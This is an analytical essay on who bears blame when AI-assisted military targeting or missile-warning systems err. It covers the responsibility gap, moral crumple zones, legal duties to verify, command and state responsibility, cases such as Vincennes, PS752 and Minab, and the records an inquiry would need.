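The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would create a "responsibility gap". Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its makers nor its users can foresee or control.
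3. When such an act does harm, neither the makers nor the users deserve blame.
4. The machine does not deserve blame either, because punishing it makes no sense.
5. So nobody deserves blame.

Sparrow added that a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Requiring human approval does not close the gap if the approving officer sees only a fused confidence score. That officer cannot foresee that a particular warning is false and so, by the first premise, does not deserve blame, despite having approved the decision.

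Critics mostly attack the first two premises. A general who adopts software that is wrong once in a hundred cases can foresee that it will make errors, even without knowing which cases it will get wrong. People often deserve blame for risks they chose to run, as the owner of a lorry firm does for skipping brake inspections. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that people throughout the chain of command share responsibility for autonomous weapons, because commanders decide where and how to use them. The same reasoning applies to a developer who conceals a known weakness and an official who buys software without testing it.

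Sharing responsibility can also dilute it. If five offices each made a small, defensible decision, each can blame the other four, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands". There may also be faults that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and the false alarm that sunlight set off in the Soviet satellite system in 1983 could be one. Most people would call that an accident if the designers had done the tests one could expect of them. The gap is therefore real but narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggested, and it concerns only blame, since a state must still answer for what its forces did.

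### Operators who absorb the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries about too much blame landing on one person. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technical system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out as soon as the equipment sent the command to close it, whether or not the valve had moved. The operators took this to mean that the valve was closed. A presidential commission named their actions as the main factor that made the accident serious, though it also criticised their training and the design of the control room. A missile-warning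 officer also depends on displays, and cannot go and check what they show.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that operators can shift blame by following the machine. Dobos and colleagues make a similar argument about moral buffering. This view seems to contradict Elish's, but each may be true at a different time. Following the machine looks safer beforehand, but after a disaster superiors and manufacturers have strong reason to blame whoever approved its advice. Operators who correctly reject that advice are not always safe either. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm.

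Not every operator fits the pattern Elish describes. An officer who ignored a radar reading that contradicted the warning would deserve some blame. To find out how much, an inquiry could play the recorded display to 20 other trained officers without telling them how the event ended. If 18 approved the warning, it would make little sense to single out the officer who was on duty. With so few people, though, the true approval rate could be between about 68% and 99%. If 18 refused, the officer would need to explain approving it. The comparison would be slightly unfair to the officer on duty, because people in a test expect tricks.

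### The duty to verify

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Many governments read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

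Courts also try not to judge with hindsight. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway because he had wrongly but honestly believed that the military situation required it.

A warning officer who has only a display may be able to do no more than read it carefully and ask one question over the telephone. The officer also doesn't plan or decide on attacks, and the duty to check falls on those who do. A president considering a response can ask whether radar confirms the warning, and can often wait. The government had years to design the display, so it could feasibly have included the radar reading. If its design made checking impossible, it should not be able to use that as a defence.

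A lawyer could object that the rule judges an attack by the means available at the time, which is a natural reading of "feasible". But the protocol also requires constant care to spare civilians during military operations and requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare before using them. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software falls under that review.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that Israel broke the duty to take precautions in Gaza, if press reports about its use of AI targeting systems are right. The reports rely largely on anonymous sources, and the Israeli military disputes them. According to the reports, officers knew that one system was wrong about roughly 10% of the people it marked. If the errors were independent, a list of 50 people would have a 99.5% chance of containing at least one mistake. An officer approving one name might honestly believe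 it was correct, while the commander who approved the whole procedure could be almost certain that it would mark some people wrongly. Every weapon sometimes hits the wrong target, so this knowledge does not by itself prove a crime, but it does make it hard for the commander to claim surprise.

### Commanders and states

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. The statute of the International Criminal Court applies this to military commanders who knew or should have known about the crimes.

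Command responsibility, which holds commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, is hard to apply to a false warning. Software is not a subordinate and commits no crimes. An officer who is honestly deceived by a display normally commits none either, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander over his or her own decisions, which would raise the question of whether recklessness is enough to convict. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge, but the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in cases of attacks on civilians. The United States is not a member of the ICC.

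State responsibility avoids most of these problems. International law treats the acts of soldiers on duty as acts of their state, even when the soldiers exceed their orders. The state must make reparation for wrongful acts whether or not any individual is found guilty.

A state that struck back after a false warning might claim self-defence because it honestly believed it was under attack. Amoroso and colleagues point out that lawyers have studied this "putative" self-defence very little, and mainly for cyberattacks. The International Court of Justice treated the necessity of self-defence as an objective question in its 2003 ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. That suggests an honest mistake would not excuse the state, though the court was not considering a false alarm.

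### Sharing warning procedures

Hayes argues that the laws of war also require states to do everything possible to avoid a nuclear war, and that sharing warning procedures with other nuclear-armed states is "a necessary and minimum starting point". His practical reason is that adversaries adjust their forces to one another's behaviour without sharing a vocabulary. Many terms in the American instruction on missile warning are unique to Strategic Command, and even allies may not know them.

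The legal claim goes further than the treaty text, which is about verifying targets, not preventing wars. The practical case for sharing procedures is stronger. If Russian officers detected American bomber crews starting their engines, as crews did in June 1980, and knew that American procedures required this step after an unconfirmed warning, they would have a harmless explanation to test. Shared procedures would also give outsiders a standard for judging a government's conduct after a mistake.

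An enemy could exploit some of this information, especially detection thresholds and gaps in coverage. But governments could keep those secret and still share definitions, the levels of warning conference and the form of a cancellation message. The United States has already made much of its 2011 instruction public without obvious harm.

### What followed real mistakes

Governments have dealt very differently with mistaken attacks, such as those by the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries, and those on Flight PS752 and the school in Minab.

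| Case | Published findings about people | Published findings about machines | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew misread sound data under stress | Aegis worked as designed, but its displays needed improvement | Medals and compensation, no discipline |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | The crew followed their rules and training | The criteria for a missile were too broad, and the Tornado's IFF had failed | No publicly known punishment |
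| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | The coordination centre accepted a battery's mistaken report | Patriot took the jet for a missile | No publicly known punishment |
| PS752, 2020 | Iran blamed the crew. Canada also blamed senior officials | The launcher's heading was wrong because the crew had not realigned it | Ten convictions and an international lawsuit |
| Minab, 2026 | A UN mission found that the United States failed to verify the target | The Pentagon has published none | Changes to Maven |

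The Vincennes investigation only partly fits Elish's pattern. It found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the errors were made by people. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) summarises this conclusion as human error by overwhelmed personnel. But the navy did not punish them. In 1990 Captain Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his period in command, and the citation did not mention the airliner. The air-warfare officer received a commendation medal. Admiral Crowe also asked for work on the displays, so the finding about Aegis did not settle whether its design was good enough.

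Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the two governments settled that case and other claims for $131.8 million, without a ruling on who was at fault. The families of Iranian victims received $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. The United States expressed regret but did not admit legal liability.

After shooting down Flight PS752, Iran offered $150,000 for each victim. In 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people and gave the longest sentence to the commander of the launcher's crew. He was at least partly to blame, since the crew had fired without the approval their rules required. But Canada's forensic team also held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open to airliners while expecting an American attack. Many families rejected the trial, saying it protected those officials. Canada,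 Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice, also in 2023.

### The unpublished inquiry into Minab

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials told Bloomberg about the Pentagon's unreleased review. They described bad intelligence, old satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. The site, wrongly listed as a military facility, went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

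Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, each side thought finding outdated records was the other's job. People might have caught the error, but Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

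The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It found that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission also rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. The planners could have aimed at the building while believing it was still military, so the charge depends on how much risk of error they knew about. The unreleased review is the most likely source of that information.

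In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the school strike, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November, 271 days after the strike, according to O'Connor. It had published its report on the Vincennes within seven weeks. UN investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no answer, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) criticises the lack of an American rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after such a strike.

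### One false warning, five sets of questions

Suppose a satellite detects sunlight reflecting off clouds over the Atlantic, near a foreign submarine. A warning officer's display shows a single line reporting two missile launches with 94% confidence, without the separate sensor readings. A working radar has detected nothing, but a software update in the spring reduced the weight given to missing radar detections because commanders wanted faster warnings. The officer approves the report after 40 seconds. A general tells the president that both the software and the duty officer have confirmed the attack, and the president orders a nearby aircraft to sink the submarine before it can fire again. The attack kills all 130 people on board the submarine, which had launched nothing.

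| Who | Question | Answer that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Was there any reason to doubt the report, and any way to follow it up? | A colleague had mentioned the radar, and the officer ignored it |
| Commander | Why treat the approval as confirmation? | The general knew that the officer could not see the sensor readings |
| Purchaser | Who accepted a display that hid them, and after what tests? | Test crews had asked for the readings, and the purchaser refused to pay |
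| Developer | Did anyone test the update on recordings of sunlight? | The tests failed, and the developer did not tell the purchaser |
| Head of state | What did the president ask, and could the order have waited? | An adviser suggested waiting three minutes for radar, and the president refused |

If none of those answers applied, the operator would deserve almost no blame. The general would probably deserve some for presenting one piece of evidence as two. The president decided to kill and had the authority to ask for more evidence, even if the general's briefing was misleading. Whether the purchaser and the developer deserve blame depends on what they knew in the spring, when they had plenty of time to think.

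Perhaps none of them would be criminally liable, because they all honestly believed that missiles were in flight. The state would still owe reparation unless a court accepted its claim of self-defence. It would also owe the sailors' families an explanation of why a radar that had detected nothing did not change the decision.

The purchaser is the easiest of the five to overlook, because the purchase happened long before the warning. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, says militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". Amoroso and colleagues want governments to assign responsibilities explicitly at the design, deployment and operational stages. In the invented case, somebody would then have had to sign for the change to the radar weighting, and an inquiry could start from that signature.

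### The records an inquiry would need

Investigators could answer these questions only if the evidence survived. They would need:

- all the sensor data that reached the software, including what it discarded
- a recording of each screen as the officer saw it
- the software version, its settings and a history of changes
- recordings of voice calls, with times
- test results, known faults and the messages about them between developer and purchaser
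- training records and shift-handover notes
- what advisers told the president and which alternatives they offered.

Such records can clear people as well as incriminate them. Without the Aegis recordings, investigators would have had to rely on the Vincennes crew's account that the airliner was descending. In the invented case, a screen recording would be the officer's best defence.

The American instruction that Hayes examined describes a communications system that tracks and logs messages, and requires theatre stations to explain known classification mistakes in their daily reports. These records would show when a warning arrived but not what the officer could see. The system also sends each message by a fast route and a slower, more survivable one, then removes the duplicate. The log should keep both copies, because a difference between them would be evidence that a fault had altered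 the message on the way, as a fault did in June 1980.

The public cannot use even complete records if the government keeps them secret. Censors removed from the instruction the ten measures that Strategic Command uses to judge its theatre warnings, so an outsider cannot say whether a particular warning met the official standard. Some secrecy is necessary, but the censors also removed the location of a relay station on Guam, which protects nothing because researchers have identified it from open sources. As in a fail-safe review, an independent panel with security clearances could read everything and publish its findings about people and procedures. The panel should also control the records, because otherwise the organisation under investigation would be holding the evidence against itself.

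A nuclear exchange would probably destroy both the records and the people who could explain them, because command centres would be among the first targets. Copies stored in a remote place would help only if there were still investigators to read them and a government to answer their questions. The best opportunity to hold anyone accountable for a nuclear warning is therefore after a harmless false alarm. Hart and Goldwater investigated such alarms in 1980, when the officers were still available to interview.
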